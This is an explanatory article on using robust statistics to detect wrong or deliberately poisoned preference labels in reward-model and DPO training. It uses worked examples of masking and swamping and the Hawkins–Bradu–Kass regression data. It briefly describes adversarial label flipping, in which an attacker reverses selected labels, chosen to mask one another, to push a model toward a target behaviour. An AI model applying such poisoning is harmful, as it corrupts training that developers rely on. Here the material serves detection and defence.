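# Detecting wrong or poisoned preference labels when outliers hide one another

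## Preference labels, reward models, masking and swamping

Preference learning is a family of methods for training language models on human comparisons. People read a prompt and two answers and pick the better one, and developers use thousands of these choices to steer a model toward the kind of answer that people pick. Some choices are mistakes, and a few may be sabotage. The natural way to find the bad ones is to fit a model to all the choices and look for those that differ from its predictions. But bad data points distort the fit, making them look normal (masking) and good points look suspicious (swamping), a problem statisticians have known about for decades. Robust statistics, the field that deals with such data, developed mostly around measurements such as lengths and weights. A preference label is harder to check because it is only a choice between two options.

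### From a choice to a trained model

A preference pair, or comparison, consists of a prompt, two answers and a label that records which answer the annotator preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected such pairs for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking are correlated, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. This dependence also matters when looking for errors, because an annotator who mistakenly ranks the worst of nine answers first creates eight wrong labels, all in favour of that answer.

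To turn choices into something a computer can optimise, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

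Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. A score difference of 0 means even odds, and with a difference of 2, the higher-scoring answer is chosen 88% of the time.

A reward model is a neural network that estimates these scores. Write $y^+$ for the chosen answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one. Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+)-r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)$$

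The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same constant to both scores for a prompt doesn't change their difference, so the scores have no absolute zero. Developers usually then train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

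Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal of high reward with a penalty on drift, and let $\beta$ set the strength of the penalty. They showed that the best language model $\pi$ for a given reward satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

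The term $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(g)$, where

$$g = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

The margin $g$ is the fitted score of the chosen answer minus the fitted score of the rejected one. With a reward model, it is $r_\phi(x,y^+)-r_\phi(x,y^-)$. A negative margin means the model gives the rejected answer the higher score, contrary to the label. Almost every method for finding bad labels starts from the margin or a similar quantity.

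The margin $g$ also determines how strongly a pair affects the model during training, because the gradient of the loss is weighted by $\sigma(-g)$. This weight is 0.12 at a margin of 2, where the model agrees with the label, and about seven times larger, 0.88, at a margin of −2, where the model contradicts it. The larger weight is sensible when the label is right, but it also gives more influence to wrong labels that the model contradicts.

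### What counts as a wrong label

A flipped label names the worse answer as the better one. Flipping swaps $y^+$ and $y^-$, so under any fixed scorer a pair with margin 2 becomes a pair with margin −2. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, wrote the resulting dataset as a mixture, the contamination model:

$$p^{(\varepsilon)} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,p_{\text{flip}}, \qquad 0 \le \varepsilon < \tfrac12$$

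The contamination rate $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong labels. It has to stay below one half because, once the clean data are no longer the majority, nothing in the data distinguishes the true pattern from a rival pattern generated by the contamination. Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw (2026) gave this reason for regression in *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference*.

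Under Bradley–Terry, an honest annotator sometimes picks the lower-scoring answer, 12% of the time at a score difference of 2 and 38% at a difference of 0.5. A label that contradicts the true scores may therefore be ordinary human variation rather than a flip in the mixture's sense, and no diagnostic that looks at one label at a time can tell the two apart.

Flips also differ in which pairs they affect. Random flips, such as those caused by lapses in an annotator's attention, are equally likely on every pair. Feature-dependent flips are more likely on some pairs than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the probability of a flip as depending on the content and on the relation between the two answers. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates a simple version in which labels flip often when the preference is weak and hardly ever when it is strong.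 *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), a study of classification, predicts that errors on examples people find hard will be more difficult to fix than random errors. Adversarial flips are made by someone who chooses which labels to reverse. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) limits how many labels the attacker can flip, and describes earlier attacks that reverse the labels on a small, selected subset of pairs to push training toward a target behaviour.

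The wider literature on label noise adds a category in which the error rate depends only on the true class, though *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) cautions that no three-way division is universally accepted. In preference pairs, the class is the side of the screen that showed the better answer, so this category describes a tendency to choose the left or right answer because of its position.

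Some flipped labels are easier to detect than others. A random flip stands out on a pair where one response is clearly better, but a flip on a near-tie is hard to distinguish from correctly labeled near-ties because its margin is also close to zero. An attacker can also choose flips that resemble one another, which mask one another most effectively.

### Outliers, masking and swamping

An outlier is an observation that appears inconsistent with the rest of the data, whether or not it is an error. Errors are not always outliers. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, showed this with twenty made-up measurements, four of them from a wrongly set instrument. One of the four, 17.64, stands out because the other values lie between 7.36 and 7.92, but the remaining three look like the correct measurements. Screening for outliers can therefore find only the wrong labels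 that are outliers.

Leverage measures how far a point's features lie from the rest, and so how strongly the point can pull the fit. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, gave the example of 47 stars plotted by temperature and brightness. Most of them follow a rising line, but four giant stars lie far off to one side and tilt the ordinary least-squares line until it slopes downward. The giants then lie no further from the line than some of the ordinary stars. The observations of the giants are correct, but they come from a different population.

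The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad data that can make it useless. The mean has a breakdown point of effectively zero, since one extreme value can move it anywhere, no matter how many good values there are. The median's is about 50%, the highest possible.

Masking occurs when bad points distort the fit so much that some or all of them no longer look unusual. Swamping occurs when the same distortion makes good points look unusual. *Outliagnostics* (Pham and Dang, 2019), a paper on visualising outliers, defines both for pairs of points in a way that is easy to test. One outlier masks another if the second shows up as an outlier only after the first is removed. An outlier swamps a good point if the good point looks unusual only while the outlier is present.

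Three numbers score a detection method when someone knows which labels are wrong:

- The detection rate, or recall, is the share of wrong labels that the method flags.
- The swamping rate is the share of clean labels that it flags. In practice this counts every false accusation, including those that would have happened with no bad data present.
- Precision is the share of flagged labels that are really wrong.

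A method with a low swamping rate can still have poor precision, because clean labels far outnumber wrong ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, a method with a detection rate of 80% and a swamping rate of 10% flags 800 wrong labels and 900 clean ones, for a precision of 47%. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (2010) calls masking the more serious failure and accepts some extra swamping to avoid it. That is reasonable in regression, where a single point can ruin the fit. It is less clearly reasonable for preference data, where deleting every flagged label in this example would remove more clean labels than wrong ones.

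### Two flips that hide each other

Suppose a fixed scorer, built without any of the labels under test, assigns margins to nine pairs. Eight clean pairs get 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.3 and 1.7, and one flipped pair gets −2. The classical test computes a z-score for each margin (its distance from the mean in standard deviations) and flags any pair with a z-score above 2.5 or below −2.5. The nine margins have a mean of 1.56 and a standard deviation of 1.35, so the flipped pair has a z-score of −2.64 and the test flags it.

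Adding a second flip, also at −2, lowers the mean to 1.2 and raises the standard deviation to 1.70. Each flip then scores −1.89, and the test flags nothing. Deleting either flip returns the other's score to −2.64, so the two flips mask each other in Pham and Dang's sense.

The remedy is to measure distance with statistics that a minority of bad points cannot move far. The median of the ten margins is 1.95, and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that value, is 0.20. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data and gives 0.297. Each flip now scores (−2 − 1.95)/0.297, or about −13.3, and no clean pair scores beyond 1.2.

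| Data | Centre and spread | Score of each flip | Flips caught | Clean pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 clean, 1 flip | mean, standard deviation | −2.64 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 8 |
| 8 clean, 2 flips | mean, standard deviation | −1.89 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 8 |
| 8 clean, 2 flips | median, scaled MAD | −13.3 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 8 |

The two flips would still be missed if they were far more extreme than −2. With both at minus one million, their z-scores only reach −1.90, because outliers inflate the standard deviation as fast as they move away. Iglewicz and Hoaglin cite a proof that no z-score in a sample of $n$ can exceed $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$. This limit is 2.67 for nine points, so even the single flip only just passed the cut-off. If a share $p$ of the margins sits at one outlying value, the z-scores of those margins stay below $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ however large the dataset. With one label in five flipped,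 this limit is 2, and with more than roughly 14% flipped, the z-scores cannot reach a cut-off of 2.5.

The median has a breakdown point of 50%, so it can fail once half the labels are flipped. With nine flips at −2 against the eight clean pairs, the median is −2, so the flips look normal and the test flags all eight correct labels.

### Why preference labels are harder than this

The example had ten numbers with sizes, and a scorer that the bad labels could not touch. Real preference data usually offer neither.

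A preference label is binary, so a flipped label looks exactly like a correct one. In numeric data, by contrast, a misplaced decimal point can turn 6.31 into 63.1, and the size of the error reveals it. All the evidence against a flipped label comes from the margin, so it depends on whatever produced the margin.

Each comparison also usually has only one label, so there is no second opinion to check it against. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by a single contractor to save money. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a public dataset with four annotations per pair, and discards three at random to imitate typical practice. Some datasets do have several labels per comparison. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) found four suitable public ones, with roughly 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons each after processing.

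More annotators would help correct careless mistakes, but would not settle which label is right. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts on each MultiPref item disagreed on 50.1% of items, on a scale that allowed ties. On the 2,885 items where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. It would be odd to call either group's answers flipped when each group agreed internally. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) notes that such questions lack an unambiguous ground truth, especially when the two answers are similar.

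Checking labels with an independent scorer avoids part of the problem. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) ran a separate reward model over public preference datasets and picked out pairs whose labels contradicted its scores. But a reward model is itself trained on preference labels, and a contradiction does not show whether the label or the score is wrong. Jha tested three language models as judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. A screen built on such a judge would tend to flag the experts' labels more often than the crowdworkers'.

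More often, the scorer is trained on the suspect labels themselves. Using the median and the MAD then can't fix the test, because the margins are already corrupt. For example, a large dataset might contain only three pairs that compare an answer in verse with an answer in prose, with the answers otherwise equal. Prose is better in all three, but two of the labels are flipped. A Bradley–Terry model can learn the value of verse only from these pairs, and it fits the two-to-one split by giving verse a bonus of ln 2, about 0.69. Both wrong labels then have a margin of +0.69, and the correct label has a margin of −0.69. The errors are masked and the correct label is swamped, even though the contamination rate of the whole dataset may be a small fraction of one percent.

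## Ten outliers in 75 observations: the Hawkins–Bradu–Kass data

The three verse pairs have a well-known counterpart in ordinary regression, where the labels are numbers and the same failure is easier to follow. Hawkins, Bradu and Kass invented the dataset in 1984, and statisticians still use it to test methods for finding outliers. It has 75 rows, each with three features and a response, and SAS's *Example 12.6 Hawkins-Bradu-Kass Data* prints them all. The rows fall into three groups:

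| Cases | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Response $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 (outliers) | 9.3 to 10.8 | 19.6 to 21.5 | 28.3 to 31.7 | 9.5 to 10.8 |
| 11–14 (good, far out) | 11 to 12 | 23 to 34 | 34 to 37 | −0.4 to 0.7 |
| 15–75 (ordinary) | 0 to 3.4 | 0 to 3.4 | 0.2 to 3.4 | −1.0 to 0.9 |

In the ordinary rows, the response is noise around zero, whatever the features. Cases 11–14 have far larger features but responses still near zero, so they fit the pattern and are called good leverage points. Cases 1–10 are bad leverage points, with features almost as far out but responses about 10 too high. R Documentation's *Hawkins, Bradu, Kass's Artificial Data* counts all fourteen as outliers because their features are extreme, but only the first ten have wrong responses. In a preference dataset, cases 1–10 would be a batch of flipped labels on one unusual kind of prompt, and cases 11–14 would be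 the few correct labels on that kind.

### Leaving out one case at a time

A residual is the observed response minus the fitted one. An outlier pulls the fit towards itself and so shrinks its own residual, which is why the standard test deletes the suspected case before fitting. The result is the externally studentized residual:

$$t_i = \frac{y_i - x_i^\top\hat\beta_{(i)}}{\hat\sigma_{(i)}\sqrt{1+x_i^\top (X_{(i)}^\top X_{(i)})^{-1}x_i}}$$

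The subscript $(i)$ marks quantities computed from the other $n-1$ rows. The numerator is the difference between the response and the value predicted from those rows, $\hat\sigma_{(i)}$ is their typical residual, and the square root accounts for the greater uncertainty of predictions far from the data. A common procedure is to flag a row if $|t_i|$ exceeds 2.5, delete it and then look for others.

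This works well for a single outlier. When there are ten, deleting one leaves nine in the fit. Ordinary least squares on the printed rows gives case 1 a $t$ of only about 1.6, for these reasons:

- The numerator is 3.6, because the nine remaining outliers have nearly the same features as case 1 and hold the fit up near it. With all ten outliers gone, the gap would be 9.7.
- The scale $\hat\sigma_{(i)}$ is 2.23, about four times the standard deviation of the responses in the ordinary rows (0.56). The remaining outliers inflate it.
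- The square root is 1.03, so it hardly matters. Nine close neighbours make the features of case 1 look ordinary.

If none of the ten were in the fit, case 1 would score around 16.

All ten outliers score between 1.2 and 2.1 and pass the test. Cases 11–14, the four good leverage points, score −4.0, −5.3, −3.0 and −2.7 and are the only cases the test flags. Deleting them makes the outliers harder to detect, because no remaining row that far out is inconsistent with the outliers. The plane $y = 0.35x_3 - 0.6$ then passes within 1.5 of every remaining row, including all ten outliers.

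The hat matrix $H = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$, which turns observed responses into fitted ones, explains both errors. Its entry $h_{ij}$ is the weight of response $j$ in the fitted value of case $i$, and its diagonal entry $h_{ii}$ is the leverage of case $i$. If response $j$ contains an error $\gamma_j$, the residual of case $i$ is on average

$$\gamma_i - \sum_j h_{ij}\gamma_j$$

The sum masks an outlier by cancelling part of its own error. A good point has no error of its own, so only the sum remains, which is called swamping. The full least-squares fit predicts 6.3 at case 1, where the response is 9.7, and 7.6 at case 11, where the response is −0.2. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) cites two older studies of pairs of points, which found that the degree of masking depends on the residuals, the leverages and the off-diagonal entries of $H$.

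Looking for high leverage doesn't help much either. If $k$ rows have identical features, none of them can have a leverage above $1/k$, so no single row in a large enough group stands out. Pitsoulis and Zioutas (2009), in *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares*, describe this as a central difficulty with grouped outliers. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a row's features lie from the mean relative to their spread, is between 1.9 and 2.3 for cases 1–10. Some ordinary rows have distances at least as large, and the cut-off in SAS's *Robust Regression Examples* is 3.06. A robust version, which uses a centre and spread that the far rows cannot distort, gives cases 1–10 distances of about 30 to 33. But it also gives cases 11–14 distances of 37 to 41, because it measures only whether the features are unusual.

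The same problem occurs in less extreme data. Centofanti and colleagues simulated 200 cases with 20 outliers. Ordinary least squares missed several outliers and flagged many clean cases, while their robust fit found all 20 and flagged almost no clean cases.

### One shift for every observation

Yiyuan She and Art Owen, in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, start from another way to read the studentized residual. Testing case $i$ is the same as adding one parameter to the regression, a shift that applies to case $i$ alone, and asking whether it differs from zero. Nobody knows in advance which cases need a shift, so their mean-shift model gives one to every case:

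$$y = X\beta + \gamma + \varepsilon$$

A nonzero $\gamma_i$ marks case $i$ as an outlier. The model has more unknowns than data points, and setting $\gamma = y$ would fit everything perfectly and explain nothing. The fit therefore has to pay for its shifts. With an $L_1$ penalty, which charges in proportion to their size, it minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert y - X\beta - \gamma\rVert^2 + \sum_i \lambda_i|\gamma_i|$$

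The algorithm alternates between the two sets of unknowns:

1. Subtract the current shifts from the responses and fit $\beta$ by ordinary least squares.
2. Compute the residuals $y - X\beta$ and turn them into new shifts with a thresholding rule.
3. Repeat until the shifts stop changing.

The $L_1$ penalty leads to soft thresholding, which sets the shift to zero if the residual is within $\pm\lambda_i$ and otherwise to the residual moved towards zero by $\lambda_i$. Hard thresholding also sets the shift to zero for small residuals, but for large ones it sets the shift to the whole residual. She and Owen prove that, with either rule, no step increases the corresponding objective. For soft thresholding on these data, they use $\lambda_i = \hat\sigma\sqrt{2(1-h_{ii})\log n}$, which is at most about 2.9 robust standard deviations with $n = 75$.

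Soft thresholding gave cases 11–14 shifts of −8.6, −9.7, −7.6 and −8.4, and every other case a shift of zero. Changing $\lambda$ didn't help, because cases 11–14 looked like outliers at every relevant setting. Hard thresholding gave cases 1–10 shifts between 9.7 and 10.8, close to the true value of 10, and gave the other cases no shift.

| Method | Cases flagged | Outliers found | Good points flagged |
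|---|---|---|---|
| Studentized residual, cut-off 2.5 | 11–14 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 65 |
| Robust distance of the features | 1–14 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 65 |
| Mean shift, soft thresholding | 11–14 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 65 |
| Mean shift, hard thresholding | 1–10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 65 |

### Why a capped pull is still too strong

The two rules differ only in what they do with large residuals. Putting the best soft-thresholded shift back into the objective leaves each residual $r$ with a cost of

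$$\rho(r) = \begin{cases} r^2/2 & \text{if } |r|\le\lambda\\ \lambda|r| - \lambda^2/2 & \text{if } |r|>\lambda\end{cases}$$

This is the loss of Huber's estimator, a classic robust method. The loss is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. For a fixed noise scale, the $L_1$ mean-shift model and Huber's estimator therefore give the same coefficients.

Huber's coefficients solve $\sum_i \psi(r_i)\,x_i = 0$, where $\psi$ is the slope of the loss, so each case affects the fit through $\psi(r_i)$ times its features. Huber's loss caps $\psi$ at $\lambda$ but doesn't cap the features. An outlier with $x_3$ near 30 still affects that coefficient as much as many ordinary rows do, and there are ten such outliers and four good points at that end of the range. A single row with extreme enough features can move the fit arbitrarily far, so the breakdown point is 0. Least absolute deviations,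 which minimises the sum of absolute residuals, has the same weakness. *The Derivative of Influence Function, Location Breakdown Point, Group Leverage* (2016) reports that cases 11–14 have the largest residuals when this method is fitted to these data.

For any thresholding rule $\Theta$, She and Owen show that $\psi(r) = r - \Theta(r)$, so the part of a residual that the shift doesn't absorb still pulls on the fit. Soft thresholding leaves a pull of $\lambda$, however extreme the outlier. Hard thresholding absorbs the whole residual and leaves no pull, so the final coefficients are those of a least-squares fit to the 65 good rows.

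Methods whose pull falls to zero in this way are called redescending. Tukey's bisquare, another example, reduces the pull gradually rather than all at once. In preference learning, the reward-modelling method R3M has since used the individual shift, and Hölder-DPO, a variant of DPO, has used the redescending pull.

However, a redescending objective is not convex, so it can have several local minima, and the starting point can determine which one the algorithm reaches. Unless the threshold is tight, one local minimum in these data is a plane that runs close to the ten outliers and gives cases 11–14 zero weight. Convex objectives avoid this problem, but She and Owen cite a 1987 textbook by Rousseeuw and Leroy for the view that no convex criterion can be robust.

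### A fit and a scale to start from

Most redescending methods therefore begin with a cruder fit that outliers cannot pull far. Least median of squares chooses the coefficients with the smallest median squared residual, so only half the rows have to lie close to the fit. In SAS's example, this fit gives cases 1–10 large residuals and cases 11–14 small ones.

Least trimmed squares (LTS) adds up the $k$ smallest squared residuals and leaves out the rest:

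$$\min_\beta \sum_{j=1}^{k} r^2_{(j)}(\beta), \qquad r^2_{(1)}\le r^2_{(2)}\le\dots\le r^2_{(n)}$$

With $k$ just over half of $n$, the breakdown point is close to 50%. Raising $k$ discards fewer good rows but lowers the breakdown point, which falls to $1/n$ when $k = n$. The analyst has to choose $k$ without knowing how many outliers there are. Pitsoulis and Zioutas replace this choice with a fixed penalty for each deleted row. This amounts to a mean-shift model with the same penalty for every nonzero shift, whatever its size, and hard thresholding solves the same kind of problem. *Outlier detection in state-space models using mean-shift penalisation* (2025) applies this fixed penalty to time series.

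A robust fit also supplies a robust estimate of the noise, which matters just as much. With the least-squares scale of 2.25, the threshold for case 1 would be 6.4. Its initial residual is only 3.4, so the first pass would treat it as clean. With a robust scale of 0.56, the threshold would be 1.6, and the first pass would set aside all fourteen far cases. Later passes could restore cases 11–14 once the outliers no longer distorted the fit. She and Owen took the scale from LTS but started with every shift at zero, and hard thresholding still found the right answer, though they warn against expecting this in general.

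Computing the exact LTS fit is impractical even for 75 rows, because there are about $3\times10^{21}$ ways to choose 40 of them. Fast algorithms fit many small random subsets and keep the best fit, relying on at least one subset containing no outliers. If 30% of the rows are bad, a 99% chance of drawing at least one clean subset takes 17 draws with 4 rows per subset, about 970 with 15, and about 260 million with 50. A subset needs at least as many rows as the model has coefficients, so the number of draws grows exponentially with dimension. She and Owen call 15 dimensions already large for most robust methods. For bigger problems they use a faster procedure by Peña and Yohai, which performs well in practice but doesn't necessarily have a high breakdown point. Reward models have millions or billions of parameters, so nobody can find a robust starting fit for one by drawing random subsets.

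### Direct and indirect methods

Hadi and Simonoff (1993), whom She and Owen follow, divide outlier detection methods into two families. Indirect methods fit the model robustly and then flag the cases with large residuals, as LTS does. Direct methods search for the outliers themselves, adding or removing cases as they go. The best-known direct method is forward search, which Atkinson (2009), in *Regression Diagnostics and the Forward Search 1*, introduces because deletion tests fail when several outliers are alike. The analyst starts with a small subset that looks clean, adds the cases that agree best with the current fit, and watches for a sudden change in the fit. Backward selection starts with all the data and removes suspects. Its simplest version removes the case with the largest studentized residual, so here it would first delete case 12, a good point.

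Forward search has the safer starting point, but only if the first subset is clean. Atkinson had proposed combining the two families in 1986, using least median of squares on subsamples to identify a group of suspected outliers and then single-case deletion to check them.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces*, delete random groups of cases instead. They measure each case's influence against many random subsets of the other data and record the largest and smallest values. The largest value counters masking, because a masked outlier stands out in a subset that contains few of the other outliers. In the 75-row example, about one in 900 subsets of half the data would leave out all nine other outliers. The smallest value counters swamping, because a good point looks normal in at least one subset. On gene-expression data, the largest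 value flagged 11 cases and the smallest flagged 7 of those. The combined procedure kept those 7. Zhao and colleagues report better results than She and Owen's method in high-dimensional simulations, and note that the older method came with no guarantee of finding the outliers.

### Results on larger simulated datasets

She and Owen tested hard thresholding on simulated datasets of 1,000 rows, running each setting 100 times. In the hardest settings, all the outliers shared one far-off location and had responses 5 too high. She and Owen left out the results for the direct methods because they did so badly. The table shows the percentage of outliers missed, followed by the percentage of good points flagged. All its results are for 15 features, with the outliers at their most distant location. The MM-estimator refines a robust starting fit with a redescending loss, and Gervini and Yohai's method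 reweights such a fit in one step.

| Method | 1% outliers | 5% outliers | 10% outliers | 20% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard thresholding | 0.8 / 0.7 | 0.7 / 1.2 | 0.6 / 1.6 | 0.4 / 2.1 |
| MM-estimator | 3.4 / 0.3 | 7.3 / 0.1 | 20.0 / 0.2 | 96.0 / 1.3 |
| Gervini and Yohai | 3.6 / 0.3 | 8.2 / 0.1 | 12.2 / 0.1 | 24.1 / 0.1 |
| LTS | 1.4 / 0.7 | 4.0 / 0.3 | 89.5 / 0.1 | 100.0 / 0.5 |

The 5% and 10% columns are probably the most realistic, since *Multiple Outliers in Linear Regression* (Wisnowski, 1999) puts the average share of unusual observations at 5 to 10% in many industries. The MM-estimator missed nearly all the outliers when they made up 20% of the data, even though its breakdown point is far higher. A high breakdown point guarantees only that the error in the fit stays finite, and a modest tilt in the fit is enough to hide outliers of this size.

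Hard thresholding did much better on masking and slightly worse on swamping. With 10 outliers in 1,000 rows, it flagged about 10 real ones and 7 good points, for a precision of 59%. With 200 outliers, its precision was about 92%.

Nojavan, Moon and Ahn (2026), in *A Nonconvex Framework for Joint Sparse Sample Weighting and Parameter Estimation*, tested higher contamination on 600 rows with 6 features and the outliers in a single cluster. At 20% contamination, She and Owen's method found 93% of the outliers and LTS found 97%. At 30% the figures fell to 16% and 38%, and at 40% to 1% and 3%. Almost every row that LTS discarded at 40% was good, and it discarded about two-fifths of all the good rows. At that level, both methods predicted new data worse than ordinary least squares did.

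Neither method had ideal settings in this test. LTS always kept 75% of the rows, so it could not exclude every outlier when 40% of the rows were contaminated. Nojavan and colleagues tuned the other method by cross-validation. She and Owen consider cross-validation unreliable for this purpose because a large prediction error can mean either poor coefficients or an outlier. But anyone with real data would also have to choose these settings without knowing the contamination rate.

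She and Owen also point out that even the true coefficients would not separate all the outliers from the good points, because the two groups' residuals overlap. With a noise standard deviation of 1 and outliers shifted by 5, a cut-off of 2.5 on the true residuals misses 0.6% of the outliers and flags 1.2% of the good points. Hard thresholding came close to these rates in the simulations, so masking accounted for little of its remaining error. With a shift of only 2, the same cut-off would miss 69% of the outliers.

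## How wrong labels flatten a reward model

The outliers in the Hawkins–Bradu–Kass data tilted a plane towards themselves. Wrong labels usually flatten a preference model instead, moving the scores of better and worse answers closer together so that no label looks very surprising.

This happens because a Bradley–Terry fit is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer, $r(x,y)=\beta^\top\varphi(x,y)$. The margin of a pair is then $g=\beta^\top z$, where $z=\varphi(x,y^+)-\varphi(x,y^-)$ is the difference between the features of the chosen and the rejected answer. The loss $-\log\sigma(\beta^\top z)$ is that of a logistic regression without an intercept, and flipping a label turns $z$ into $-z$. A neural reward model also learns the features, but its last layer is usually such a weighted sum. Results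 about logistic regression hold for that layer if the features stay fixed, but they apply to the whole network only by analogy.

### Why the slope shrinks instead of exploding

In linear regression, a single outlier can push a coefficient to any size. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) proved in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* that outliers added to a logistic regression can never send its coefficients to infinity, though many statisticians had believed they could. The added outliers can still drive the slope to zero.

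Both proofs compare other fits with a flat one, which gives each of $n$ cases a loss of $\log 2$. The best fit therefore never has a total loss above $n\log 2$. In ordinary data the two labels overlap, so a slope in any direction puts at least one of the original cases on the wrong side. Making the slope steeper raises the loss of that case without limit, and beyond some steepness that loss alone exceeds $n\log 2$. Adding outliers raises the bound on total loss a little but doesn't remove the misfitted case, so the slope stays bounded.

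Croux and colleagues flatten the slope by adding two cases for each feature, both at the same extreme value but with opposite labels. Any noticeable slope along that feature would make one of the two labels extremely improbable, so the best fit has to be almost flat. With $k$ features, $2k$ added cases are enough however large the clean dataset is, so the breakdown point approaches zero as the data grow. The most damaging cases are bad leverage points, which have extreme feature values and labels that contradict the trend in the clean data.

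This kind of failure is also hard to notice. When a coefficient grows without limit, its standard error grows too, which warns the analyst. Croux and colleagues point out that there is no such warning when a slope shrinks to zero.

Croux and colleagues demonstrated the effect on 39 observations from a 1947 experiment on whether breathing in air made blood vessels in the skin of the fingers constrict. The two features are the logarithms of the volume and rate of the air, and their fitted slopes are 5.22 and 4.63. They added a 40th observation, labelled as a constriction, and varied its volume and rate together. When both are high, the label is plausible and the slopes hardly change. When both are very low, the label is wrong, and both slopes approach zero as the volume and rate fall further. The share of observations that the model classifies correctly can then fall close to 50%, no better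 than guessing.

A simulation with several outliers gave a similar result. Each of 1,000 samples had 100 observations and two features, both with a true slope of 0.141. Croux and colleagues then added to each sample 11 bad leverage points, which had reversed labels and features spread about three times as widely. The table shows the average estimates from ordinary maximum likelihood and from a weighted version.

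| Data | Fit | First slope | Second slope | Original observations classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clean | Ordinary | 0.145 | 0.149 | 63.8% |
| 100 clean | Weighted | 0.147 | 0.151 | 63.4% |
| 100 clean, 11 bad | Ordinary | 0.023 | 0.025 | 59.4% |
| 100 clean, 11 bad | Weighted | 0.136 | 0.135 | 63.5% |

The outliers reduced each slope by more than 80% but lowered accuracy by only 4.4 percentage points. Accuracy depends on which side of the boundary each case falls, and most cases can stay on the same side even when the slope is much flatter.

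Less extreme errors sometimes do harm too. Victoria-Feser (2002), in *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, flipped randomly chosen responses in simulated samples. With one set of true coefficients, flipping 1% of the responses biased the ordinary fit. With another, flipping 5% had almost no effect on some of the coefficient estimates. Where contamination biased the estimates, it also tended to lower the estimated standard errors, which would have made an analyst more confident in a worse fit.

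### Weights from robust distances

The weighted fit in the table gives bad leverage points a weight of zero. Finding them requires a measure of distance that they cannot distort, and Croux and colleagues use the minimum covariance determinant (MCD). It works in three steps:

1. Find the $h$ observations whose features form the tightest cloud, meaning that their covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. Croux and colleagues set $h$ to about three-quarters of the data, which tolerates up to 25% of bad points.
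2. Take the centre and spread of the features from those $h$ observations alone, and measure every observation's distance from that centre.
3. Give an observation a weight of 1 if its distance is below a cut-off and 0 otherwise, then fit the logistic regression as usual. With two features the cut-off is 2.72, which 97.5% of normally distributed points would pass.

The review *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017) compares classical distances with distances based on the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), using a set of wines with 13 measurements each. Seven wines stood out clearly by their MCD distances, but the classical distances flagged none of them. According to the review, the usual cut-off often flags too many points.

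An ordinary logistic fit can fail to reveal even a single outlier. Valdora and Yohai (2026), in *Robust estimation in generalized linear models based on the normal quantiles*, analysed 33 leukaemia patients, predicting survival beyond 52 weeks from white blood cell count and a characteristic of the cells. The ordinary fit gave a coefficient for white blood cell count of −0.032 per 10,000 cells, and no patient stood out. Without patient 15, the coefficient was −0.235, about seven times as large. Weighting by distance gave the same −0.235 with all 33 patients included, and patient 15 then had a clearly outlying residual.

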